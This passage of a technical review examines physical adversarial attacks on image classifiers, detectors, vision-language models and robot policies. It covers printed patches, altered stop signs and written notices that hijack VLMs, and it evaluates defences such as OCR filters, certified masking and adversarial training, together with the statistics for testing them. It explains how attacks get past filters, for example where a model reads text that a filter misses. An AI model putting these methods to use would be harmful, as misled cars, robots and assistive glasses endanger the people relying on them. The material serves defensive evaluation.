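Early experiments showed that an altered image could still mislead a classifier after somebody printed and photographed it, which raised fears about self-driving cars. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and the models recognised the signs in most of the pictures. The researchers argued that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances.

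Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) by computing a pattern for many views at once. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos from various viewpoints. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern that does best on average:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(p,t)\big]$$

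Here $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a brightness. $T$ specifies which conditions are included and how often each occurs, and $J(p,t)$ measures how strongly pattern $p$ pushes the model towards the attacker's answer under $t$.

The formula concerns expected performance over a chosen range, and an average doesn't show how performance varies within that range. Suppose $T$ covers distances from 1 to 5 m evenly. A pattern that succeeds 80% of the time at every distance has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds up to 4.2 m and never beyond.

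The formula does not guarantee that a pattern will work outside the range. The average excludes distances above 5 m, so two patterns with equal scores could behave completely differently at 6 m, and only a test can show whether either works there. The average also applies only to the model used in the calculation and to simulated viewing conditions. If the simulation leaves out motion blur, a patch may fail even at 3 m, which is within the range.

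In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in all of the lab photos and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The narrow range that Lu, Sibai and colleagues found therefore held for the signs they tested, but not for all altered signs.

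The experiment did not test a complete driving system. A classifier only has to label a sign, but a car must also find it in the street. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that detectors, which find and label objects, are harder to mislead. The 84.8% is also a share of frames, so its effect on a car depends on how the car combines frames over time.

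### One patch seen from thousands of positions

With AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang measure a patch's operational envelope, the conditions under which it works, in a 3D reconstruction of a real scene. They take a patch computed for one photo, the "anchor view", and attach it to the object's surface in the reconstruction. AdvScene then renders the scene from new camera positions, with and without the patch, and gives the images to a vision model. Because the patch stays the same, any change in its success must come from the view or from errors in the reconstruction.

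To check for such errors, they printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photos of each. They rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also used a common shortcut, reshaping the flat patch for each view and pasting it onto the image. The table gives the attack success rate in percent against one image classifier.

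| Distance | Angle | Real photos | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
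| All photos | All angles | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Close up and at a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of images and the real one in almost none. Beyond 3 m, the pasted patch did worse than the real one. Testing with a pasted patch can therefore overstate the danger at some distances and angles and understate it at others.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the real photos for AdvScene and 93.5% for pasting. These figures compare only the overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across the eight separate conditions, AdvScene was off by an average of 6 percentage points and pasting by 19. AdvScene still overestimated success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 m. The researchers suspect that reconstruction errors matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

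In the real photos taken at angles over 45 degrees, the patches almost never worked within 1 m but succeeded 67% of the time between 1 and 3 m, the highest rate in the table. This odd result may have arisen because the photos at the two distances mostly showed different objects. A balanced test would include photos of every object at every combination of distance and angle, with the number of photos reported for each combination.

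They then used AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. Success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away or to the side. A single photo from the anchor view would have shown the patch near its best but not this decline. Rolling the camera had less effect, but in-plane rotation roughly halved the success of text attacks on several models.

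In the driving scenes, the decline depended on which way the camera moved. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way makes the sign look more slanted and moving it the other way makes it look less slanted. Testers should report results for left and right separately. Two detectors also responded differently to the same changes in view, so models with similar results at the anchor view may not be equally vulnerable at other views.

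AdvScene also tests the averaging idea. Patches computed without averaging almost never succeeded away from the anchor view. Averaging over a wider range of conditions made patches work from many more positions, but the gains became inconsistent once the range passed a certain width.

These tests varied nine camera settings one at a time, so they did not measure how well a patch works when several settings change together. A patch might work at 30 degrees and at twice the anchor distance, yet fail when both apply. The scenes kept their original lighting and had no motion blur. The models were image classifiers and detectors, so the measured ranges don't carry over to a VLM.

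For detectors, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it. This removes errors the patch did not cause, but it can make a patch seem weaker at long range than it is. If a detector misses 70% of distant signs without the patch, the patch can add at most 30 percentage points, even if it hides every sign the detector would have found. Dividing the difference by the share of signs found without the patch, as in the net effect formula for text attacks, avoids this problem.

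### A laboratory test with cardboard people

Bagley and colleagues criticise earlier physical tests for showing isolated successes, or for reporting success rates on videos too different to compare one patch with another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example. It describes high success rates in real scenes but illustrates them with selected pictures, and gives no rate for any distance or angle.

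As an alternative, Bagley and colleagues propose using life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. A screen in front of each cut-out shows one patch after another, so the pose, clothing, background and patch position stay the same. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each frame, they recorded a detector's confidence score for "person". They repeated the measurements with a blank screen and with random noise.

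These controls were necessary because the detector also became less confident at longer distances when the screen was blank or showed noise. Without them, a tester could have mistaken an effect of distance for an effect of the patch. The patches generally became less effective as the camera moved away, but with large jumps at some distances, so measurements at 2 m and 9 m would be a poor guide to what happens at 5 m. The effect of angle was also irregular, and some patches still worked at the steepest angles.

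The protocol is good for comparing patches but less useful for predicting how a printed one will perform. A screen produces its own light and avoids printing errors, while paper depends on the light in the room. Cardboard people are flat, so they look much narrower from the side than real people do. A drop in confidence may not make the detector miss anyone, so testers should also report missed detections. In separate trials with real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most cases.

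The researchers ran the laboratory tests on YOLOv2, the same detector they had used to compute the patches. They also tried the patches on other detectors in the physical setup, but left out the results because the patches did not transfer well enough. Those results would have been useful, since an attacker often does not know which model a camera uses. If other researchers leave out similar failures, published success rates will make patches look more dangerous than they are.

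### From simulation to a robot arm

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports the clearest figures from a real robot. An arm controlled by OpenVLA attempted each of two tasks 50 times with an 18 cm printed patch in view and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

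The patch ruined 83% and 86% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded, by the net effect formula. In the simulated tests, OpenVLA normally completes about 76.5% of the tasks but failed 81% of the time with a patch, so the net effect there was about 75%. These figures don't establish whether the patch lost effectiveness between simulation and reality, because the tasks, cameras and scenes were different. The real patch roughly faced the overhead camera throughout, so the experiment shows that a patch can work on a real arm from a favourable view, but not how far the view could change before the patch stopped working.

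The real arm also did not attempt the tasks with a harmless printed pattern in view. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in simulation how much such a pattern could matter. They tested five robot models on four sets of tasks. Two were VLAs, and the other three, called world action models, also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, from 400 runs per condition. The computed patch is the more effective of their two on average, and they used only FastWAM to compute it.

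| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

For FastWAM, the random pattern alone caused more than half of the total drop. Robots that have overfitted to familiar scenes may fail because of any large, unfamiliar sheet on the table. The random pattern had much less effect on LaWAM, so one model's control result can't be applied to another.

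A patch's position on the table is another condition to test. When Liu and colleagues moved the same computed patch to three other places, π0 completed 51% to 83% of its tasks, compared with 26% at the original position. They also printed their patches and report that these disrupted a real robot, but they give no success rates for those trials in the main text.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results in columns headed "simulated" and "physical", but both columns come from tests in a simulator. The headings describe the training data of the model used to compute the patch, which came from simulated scenes in one case and real scenes in the other. One version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 5.75% of its tasks in the "simulated" column and 40.25% in the "physical" column. This difference is easy to mistake for a measure of how much effect a patch loses between simulation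 and reality.

Lu and colleagues tested the patch on a real robot in three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed all nine attempts. They suggest that clutter, noise, blur and stronger perspective make attacks harder in real scenes, and that smoothing of the robot's movements can partly correct a bad decision. Both explanations are plausible, but a simulator result can't confirm the second. The nine failures also can't show how large the patch's effect is, because there is no matching count of runs without it.

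A direct measurement would use the same robot model, task and patch in a simulator and on the real arm. Each setting would need runs with no patch, a random pattern and the computed patch. Repeating the runs from several camera positions and at several light levels would show whether the loss grows as the view gets worse. None of the three robot studies reports such a comparison.

### Commercial traffic sign recognition

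Commercial cars were much harder to attack than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from popular US brands, using patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Carmakers do not publish their recognition models, so the researchers computed the patches on public ones, as the original studies had done.

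The researchers first tested their copies of the three attacks on research models. Two came close to their published success rates (60.5% against a published 63.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%), and the third exceeded its published rate (84.5% against 60.5%), so poor copying is unlikely to explain the attacks' low success rate on cars. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model had any effect, a success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% in tests on models other than the one used to compute the patch.

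The other two combinations show why this is not proof of safety. Wang and colleagues report that attacks could succeed every time against a specific function of one car model. In one such case, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Some cars are vulnerable, but a result on one car is weak evidence about how another will perform.

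One reason may be that patches often fail on models other than the one used to compute them. Wang and colleagues found another possible cause, which they call spatial memorization. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it stores the sign and its location until the car has passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a system therefore has to work at every moment when the system might detect the sign, while an attack that makes the system report a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

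If $s_i$ is the chance that the attack works at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_i s_i \qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_i (1-s_i)$$

Suppose a car sees a sign at 20 moments as it approaches, and an attack's success at each moment is independent of the others. A patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment would then hide it for the whole approach only 12% of the time, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment would succeed at least once in 88% of approaches. In practice, consecutive frames look alike, so complete hiding is more likely than 12% and a single false detection is less likely than 88%. The success rate over a whole approach can still differ greatly from the rate at each moment. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even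 when the attacker had full access to the model.

The practical effect of the stop-sign attack, which succeeded in 84.8% of video frames, also depends on how the car uses memory. A car that takes a majority vote over the frames would probably misread the sign, but one that remembers a stop sign after a single correct detection might get it right, if it read some of the remaining 15% of frames correctly.

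A road test could help separate the two explanations by recording how far away the car is when its display first shows the sign. If the distance is the same with and without the patch, the patch probably had no effect on the recognition model. If the distance is shorter with the patch, the patch worked for part of the approach, until the car recognized the sign correctly and stored the result.

A car or robot that relies only on a VLA with no record of earlier images would lack this protection against hiding attacks. A patch that worked for only part of the approach could still make the car or robot miss a sign when it needed to brake.

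## Testing defences over the whole operating range

A defence has to work in every condition in which an attacker could otherwise mislead the model, and it has to leave useful reading intact in those same conditions. Let $\theta$ be one combination of distance, angle and light, and $\Theta$ the system's operating range. A defence $D$ passes if, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$s_D(\theta)\le e(\theta)+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_D(\theta)\ge u(\theta)-\delta$$

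Here $s_D$ is the attack success rate with the defence on, and $e$ is how often the model gives the attacker's answer when no attack is present. The share of questions about genuine signs that the model answers correctly is $u$ without the defence and $u_D$ with it. The tester chooses the small margins $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in advance.

A defence needs to stop the attack while still letting the model read genuine signs. Testers need to check both, because a defence that blocked every image would also stop every attack. Each combination of distance, angle and light therefore needs photos of the attack, of genuine signs and of a blank sheet, and the model should be run on each photo with the defence on and off to measure the defence's effect.

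### Finding, scoring and blurring text

Li and colleagues built a filter called TaCo-Guard for the smart-glasses attacks described earlier. It works in three steps before the VLM receives the photo:

1. EasyOCR, a free OCR program, finds and transcribes each piece of text.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.

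The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after filtering, for six of the twelve models and four of the six tasks. A single 0 means the attack never succeeded, even without the filter.

| Model | Analysing a scene | Exit direction | Path safety | Describing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 12 | 100 → 15 | 69 → 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 → 4 | 23 → 0 | 88 → 8 | 77 → 12 |
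| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 → 0 | 54 → 8 | 0 | 92 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31 → 0 | 77 → 8 | 100 → 12 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 35 → 4 | 0 | 62 → 12 | 54 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 → 12 | 0 | 62 → 23 | 0 |

These large reductions were measured on bright photos taken within 2 m, the conditions in which EasyOCR is most likely to find the text. Some models still followed the text at 2.5 m and in dim light, but nobody has tested the filter in either condition.

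Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each task used 26 photos. With so few photos, a measured rate of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

In the path safety results, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the attacker's answer in 6 of 26 filtered photos. Qwen3-VL-235B did so in only 4, although it had followed the text in every unfiltered photo. If both models received the same filtered photos, missed notices can't easily explain all six of Claude's errors, because Qwen would probably have followed those notices too. Claude may have made out some blurred text, its answers may vary from run to run, or some errors may have had nothing to do with the text. Counting how many notices the filter found, how many it scored above 0.7 and how many it blurred would help explain the errors and show which of the three steps to improve.

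Li and colleagues say that the filter has little effect on normal use because it blurs selectively, but they give no measurements. The filter could blur genuine signs, because many of them are instructions. Suppose a wearer passes 1,000 genuine signs for every hostile one, and the filter wrongly blurs 2% of the genuine signs. It then hides 20 genuine signs, some of which may be warnings, for each attack it could stop. Li and colleagues also did not test the filter against attackers who knew about it.

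Their second defence works inside the model's vision encoder. It compares the encoder's description of each part of the original photo, $z_i$, with its description of the same part after TaCo-Guard has cleaned the photo, $\tilde z_i$. Where the two differ unusually strongly, it moves the first towards the second:

$$z_i'=(1-\lambda_i)\,z_i+\lambda_i\,\tilde z_i$$

The factor $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, depends on the size of the difference. On the exit direction task, the internal defence reduced attack success from 35% to 8% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to 0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone produced the same figures. The internal defence may preserve more of the picture, but it has no effect on a notice that EasyOCR misses during filtering, because the original and cleaned photos are identical there.

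### Blocking all text or only some of it

Ling and colleagues compared strict and loose versions of two simpler defences, an instruction to the model and a text filter. The strict instruction is to ignore all text in the scene, while the loose one is to ignore only text that is harmful or irrelevant to the task. The strict filter masks all text that OCR software finds, and the loose one masks only words on a prepared list.

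All four defences reduced attack success, and the strict filter reduced it most. The loose versions consistently let more attacks through. A word list fails when a misleading sign uses the same ordinary words as a genuine one. Ling and colleagues did not design new attacks to get around these defences, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often. They also give no separate results for distance, angle or light.

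The strict filter removes the text the system was built to read. A delivery robot that can't read door numbers, or glasses that can't read an exit sign, would fail the second condition at every distance. Masking all text makes sense only for a system that doesn't need to read, such as a robot arm that sorts objects by shape.

Instructions have one advantage over filters, because they act on the model that reads the text and don't depend on a second program that might miss text the model can read. Their weakness is that the model has to follow the developer's instruction rather than the one written on the wall.

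A defence built into the encoder can have the same drawback as a strict filter. Attention heads pass information between parts of an image, and *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses a small group of them in versions of CLIP (8 of 144 in the smallest version). The method makes CLIP harder to mislead with text but worse at reading, and the paper advises against using it where reading is useful.

*Read or Ignore?* (2025) tests this trade-off directly with RIO-Bench, a benchmark that pairs questions about the same scene so that the model has to read the text for one and ignore it for the other. A model that always relies on text, or never does, therefore does badly on half of the benchmark. Existing defences failed to balance reading and ignoring text, but a model trained on such pairs learned to use text selectively. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*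 (2026) reports that changing the vision encoders of several VLMs, without retraining them, improved their answers under attack on the same benchmark.

Another approach is to make reading optional. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction to attend to text in an image or ignore it. This suits a product where it is clear in advance whether a question requires reading. It helps less with a question such as "Is it safe to go on?", because the answer may depend on a genuine warning sign.

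Resisting misleading text need not make a model worse at reading, since the VLMs with larger language models in *SCAM* were better at both. Photographing paired scenes like those in RIO-Bench at several distances and light levels would show whether a defence still balances resistance and reading ability when the text is hard to read.

### When the model reads farther than the filter

A text filter stops working at the distance where its OCR software stops finding text, and the VLM can often read well beyond that. Tang and Shin compared OCR software with VLMs on their videos of objects filmed by people walking backwards. EasyOCR, which TaCo-Guard uses, had an F1 score of 0.296 over all frames, and Tesseract, another free program, scored 0.162. The smaller version of Hawkeye, the VLM they trained, scored 0.728. The best general models did about as well overall, so the gap does not depend on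 special training.

The difference was much smaller on the sharp first frames, where Google's commercial OCR service scored 0.822 and Hawkeye scored 0.892. A tester who compared a good OCR program with a VLM only on clear close-ups would conclude that the OCR program could find nearly all the text the VLM could read.

F1 measures how accurately text is transcribed, but a filter that masks all text only has to find it, which is easier. In a separate analysis of 160 frames, EasyOCR's text detector found some text in 141, although many were blurred. But when the text was small, the detector tended to mark the large print and miss the fine print, which Hawkeye then transcribed. A filter like TaCo-Guard also has to transcribe the text fairly accurately, because its language model can't recognise a hostile instruction from a few garbled words, so it may stop working at a shorter distance than a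 filter that masks everything.

The running example, in which the letters reach Claude $79/Z$ pixels tall from $Z$ metres away, shows where this matters most. Suppose the model's readable size is 5 pixels, the filter finds half of all notices at 10 pixels, and both follow the S-shaped curve used earlier with $k=4$. If their failures are independent, the percentages are:

| Distance | Model can read the notice | Filter finds it | Readable and missed by the filter |
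|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 100 | 100 | under 1 |
| 4 m | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 8 m | 94 | 49 | 48 |
| 11 m | 81 | 21 | 64 |
| 16 m | 49 | 6 | 46 |
| 32 m | 6 | under 1 | 6 |

At 2 m the filter looks almost perfect, and at 32 m few attacks would succeed with or without it. The danger is greatest at about 11 m, where nearly two thirds of notices are readable but get past the filter. That fraction does not measure how often the model then follows them.

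Tests of a filter should therefore concentrate on the distances over which the model's own reading fails, from where it reads 90% of random codes to where it reads 10% (9 to 27 m in this example). The same applies to blur and viewing angle, since conventional OCR programs also read tilted text less accurately than leading VLMs do. Upgrading the VLM alone can widen the gap between what it reads and what the filter reads, so the developer has to repeat the test after each upgrade.

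The filter also has to inspect the same image that the model receives. If a product sends a shrunken copy of a whole photo and later zooms in, the letters may be twice as tall in the zoomed crop, so a filter that checked only the shrunken copy could miss text that the model reads in the crop. Every crop needs its own check, after any resizing or brightening. İncidelen and colleagues found that shrinking an image can change which of two overlapping texts a model reads, so checking only a larger original is not enough either.

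A developer could close most of the gap by using the VLM, or a second copy of it, as the reader in the filter. This requires an extra request for every photo and exposes the filter to the attack, since some models carry out a written command when asked only to transcribe it.

### Training on disturbed images

Training on bad images can help a model whose errors come from unfamiliar input. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested this on VLAs for robot arms. They simulated six kinds of camera interference at three strengths, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound. They then retrained four models on data in which 30% of the examples contained one of the six kinds of interference.

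The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed under medium-strength interference, averaged over four sets of tasks, before and after this training.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Laser glare | 52.5 → 70.4 | 94.9 → 97.0 |
| Projected light | 42.5 → 45.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 |
| Laser colour stripes | 24.4 → 68.2 | 90.3 → 95.8 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 42.6 → 61.6 | 95.7 → 96.3 |
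| Electromagnetic image truncation | 4.2 → 15.6 | 74.6 → 93.2 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1 → 44.4 | 68.4 → 96.5 |

The largest gains were against blur and laser stripes, while OpenVLA barely improved against projected light. Average performance on undisturbed tasks fell slightly, by about 3% according to Lu and colleagues, but by only 1.4 percentage points when calculated from the scores in their tables. The drop was larger for π0 on the longest tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%.

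The researchers tested the retrained models on the same six kinds of interference used in training, at a strength within the training range, although the paper describes the result as robustness to disturbances outside the normal training data. A fairer test would leave one kind out of training and use it only for testing. The study did not vary distance, viewing angle or ordinary room light, and its attackers knew nothing about the models or the defence.

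The researchers tested the retrained models only in simulation. Even without the extra training, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, which use more than one camera, coped fairly well with much of the simulated interference. On a real arm, however, the versions without that training completed only 12 of 180 runs with interference, compared with 28 of 30 without it. Under electromagnetic stripes, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of simulated tasks at the highest strength and none of ten real runs. The real task was different, but the gap is so wide that a high simulated score for the retrained models is weak evidence of how they would do on the arm.

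### Agreement between masked images

A patch can mislead a model only while it is in view, so one defence is to cover different parts of the image in turn and check whether the model's decision changes. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from labelling images to controlling a robot.

CertVLA uses a set of square masks placed so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a chosen size, wherever it is. It covers the camera image with one mask, $i$, and records the movement the model proposes, $A_i$. It then adds each mask $j$ in turn and records the new movement, $A_{ij}$. The robot carries out $A_i$ if, for every $j$,

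$$d(A_{ij},A_i)\le\tau\,q_{ij}$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two movements, $q_{ij}$ is about the largest difference those two masks normally cause in scenes without an attack, and $\tau$ sets how much disagreement to allow. One of the second masks must have covered the patch, although nobody knows which. The accepted movement is therefore close to one that the model chose with the patch hidden.

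The guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. No other defence discussed here offers that. But the patch has to fit inside a square of $P$ pixels in each camera image. For a flat square patch of width $B$ facing the camera with its sides level, the guarantee applies only at distances of at least

$$Z_{\min}=\frac{fB}{P}$$

In one set of tests, $P$ was 38. If the model receives a 224-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 70-degree field of view, $f$ is 160, and an 18 cm patch must be at least 76 cm away for the guarantee to hold. Rotating the patch by 45 degrees within the image means a larger square is needed to cover it, which raises the minimum distance to 1.07 m. Text filters fail when the text is far away and small, whereas this guarantee stops applying when the patch is close and large. A camera on a robot's wrist, which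 moves close to objects, may come within the minimum distance during an ordinary task. A larger $P$ extends the protection, but Lu and colleagues found that it also made the robot less successful.

In simulation, defended robots completed 84% to 94% of their tasks on average with a patch in view, depending on the model. On a real arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten runs without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defence. The two-run improvement with the defence could easily be chance. Every movement passed the check in only three of the six successful defended runs. When no movement passes, the robot still acts on the one with the least disagreement found so far, without a guarantee. A developer could make the robot stop instead, but with the settings in the main tests, it could then stop in up to half of ordinary runs.

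The check can also be slow. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, a single decision takes more than 4,000 predictions in the worst case, although the program stops as soon as it finds an acceptable movement.

### Agreement between views or frames

*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages CLIP's predictions over several altered copies of a single digital image. The attacks made tiny changes to pixels, using full access to the model's weights. On one standard set of small photos, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 59.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 85.1% to 82.2%. The copies all come from one camera position, so the result does not show whether comparing photos from different distances or angles would stop a printed sign or patch.

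For real frames, the benefit of voting depends on where the camera is within the attack's range. Suppose a system takes a majority vote over five frames, and the attack succeeds or fails independently in each. An attack that works in 30% of frames then succeeds in 16% of votes, but one that works in 70% of frames succeeds in 84%. Voting therefore reduces the attack's success near the edge of its range and increases it well inside. Real frames are less independent, which weakens both effects. Voting gives no protection against a clearly legible notice that misleads the model in every frame.

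Comparing frames taken from positions farther apart may work better against patches, because many patches lose their effect when the camera moves to one side. A tester should choose the frames by how far the camera has moved between them. The test should also include attacks designed to work from several positions, since an attacker who knew about the comparison would prepare for it.

### Judging whether an instruction is appropriate

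Burbano and colleagues argue that neither filtering text nor checking who wrote it can protect a robot in public. A smart speaker can learn to obey only the members of one household, but a car on a public road or a drone in a disaster zone encounters strangers, some of whom have good reason to give it instructions. Road workers direct traffic with handheld signs, for example, and a car that ignored all text could not respond to them. They argue that the system has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission.

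This approach has an advantage over a separate filter because the same model reads and judges the sign, so the model cannot read a sign that the defence is unable to read. It also lets the model keep using helpful signs. But Burbano and colleagues offer it as a goal and did not build or test it, so there are no results for any distance, angle or light level, or against attackers who know about it. It may be hard to achieve, since GPT-4o recognised the risk of a collision in their experiment and still obeyed the sign.

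A test could put the same sign in two scenes, one where following it is right and one where it is dangerous. For example, a "go ahead" sign might stand beside a clear path in one photo and a blocked path in the other. A pair should count as correct only if the model moves in the first scene and stops in the second, so that a model gets no credit for obeying every sign or ignoring every sign.

Distance and light matter here too, because the model has to see both the sign and whatever contradicts it. If a lit notice is legible before the dark stairs behind it are visible, even a model with excellent judgement has no reason to doubt the notice until it gets close to the stairs. The tester should therefore vary the light on the sign and on the hazard separately.

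Some false signs contradict nothing else in view. If a notice gives the wrong direction to an exit and both corridors look alike, the photo doesn't give the model enough information to detect the error. It would need a map, a second sign or a person to ask. Better judgement alone can't solve these cases, so tests should score them separately from those in which the hazard is visible.

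## Turning measurements into a claim about use outside the laboratory

A table of success rates describes only the photos in the test. A claim about other photos has to allow for chance, for cameras that take many pictures in a row, and for combinations of conditions that the table leaves out.

### How much 42 photos can show

The rates that Li and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-235B are consistent with 28 successful attacks in 42 photos at 1 m and 12 in 42 at 2.5 m. Another 42 photos of the same kind would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range for the true rate, calculated with a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

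The usual formula is the measured rate, $\hat p$, plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of photos. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that it gives intervals that are too narrow for small ones. At a measured rate of 0% or 100%, the interval has no width at all, as if the result were certain. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also found best for yes/no results on 15 to 100 items:

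$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96.

| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 42 | 67% | 52% to 79% |
| 12 of 42 | 29% | 17% to 44% |
| 0 of 42 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The first two intervals don't overlap, so the extra distance very probably made the attack less successful. The evidence on lighting is weaker because the intervals overlap. The same model's rates are consistent with 31 successes in 56 bright photos (42% to 68%) and 27 in 56 dim ones (36% to 61%). If both sets show the same scenes, comparing them scene by scene would be a more sensitive test, because differences between scenes would cancel out.

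The last row, GPT-4o's result at 2.5 m, is compatible with a notice that misleads the glasses in one photo out of 12, which would be a serious problem in a busy station. A claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time needs far more photos. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1% failure rate below 5% requires 299 independent trials without a failure.

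These intervals don't account for scoring errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers, and Arawjo warns against running statistics directly on such judgements, even when the judge mostly agrees with people. Having a person grade a random sample of the answers makes it possible to correct the judge's rate. Suppose the judge counts 30% of 2,400 answers as successful attacks. In a random sample of 100, it counts 30 successes and a person counts 24. The corrected rate is then 24%, with a wider interval because the correction is based on only 100 answers. With 42 answers, a person can grade them all.

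The intervals also apply only to places like those tested. Li and colleagues and Ling and colleagues both describe their settings as relatively controlled, and photos taken in an office are not enough to calculate a rate for a railway station.

### Frames from one video

Because frames from one video aren't independent, they count for less than the same number of separate photos. When $n$ frames come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames in the same group, they are worth about

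$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Suppose a tester films 14 scenes, scores 30 frames from each and finds that the attack succeeds in 280 of the 420. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 62% to 71%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 420 frames are worth only about 27, and the interval widens to between 48% and 81%.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) tested video models on 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Allowing for the shared videos made its uncertainty intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, equivalent to losing more than three quarters of the trials. In simulations with few groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction still gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right width. The simplest solution is to count each video once, for example by recording whether the attack succeeded in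 its middle frame.

### One photo or a whole approach

In Ling and colleagues' vehicle tests, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 36% of the time at 5 m, 70% at 4 m, 82% at 3 m, 91% at 2 m and 93% at 1 m. The average, 74%, applies to someone who takes a single photo and is equally likely to stand at any of the five distances.

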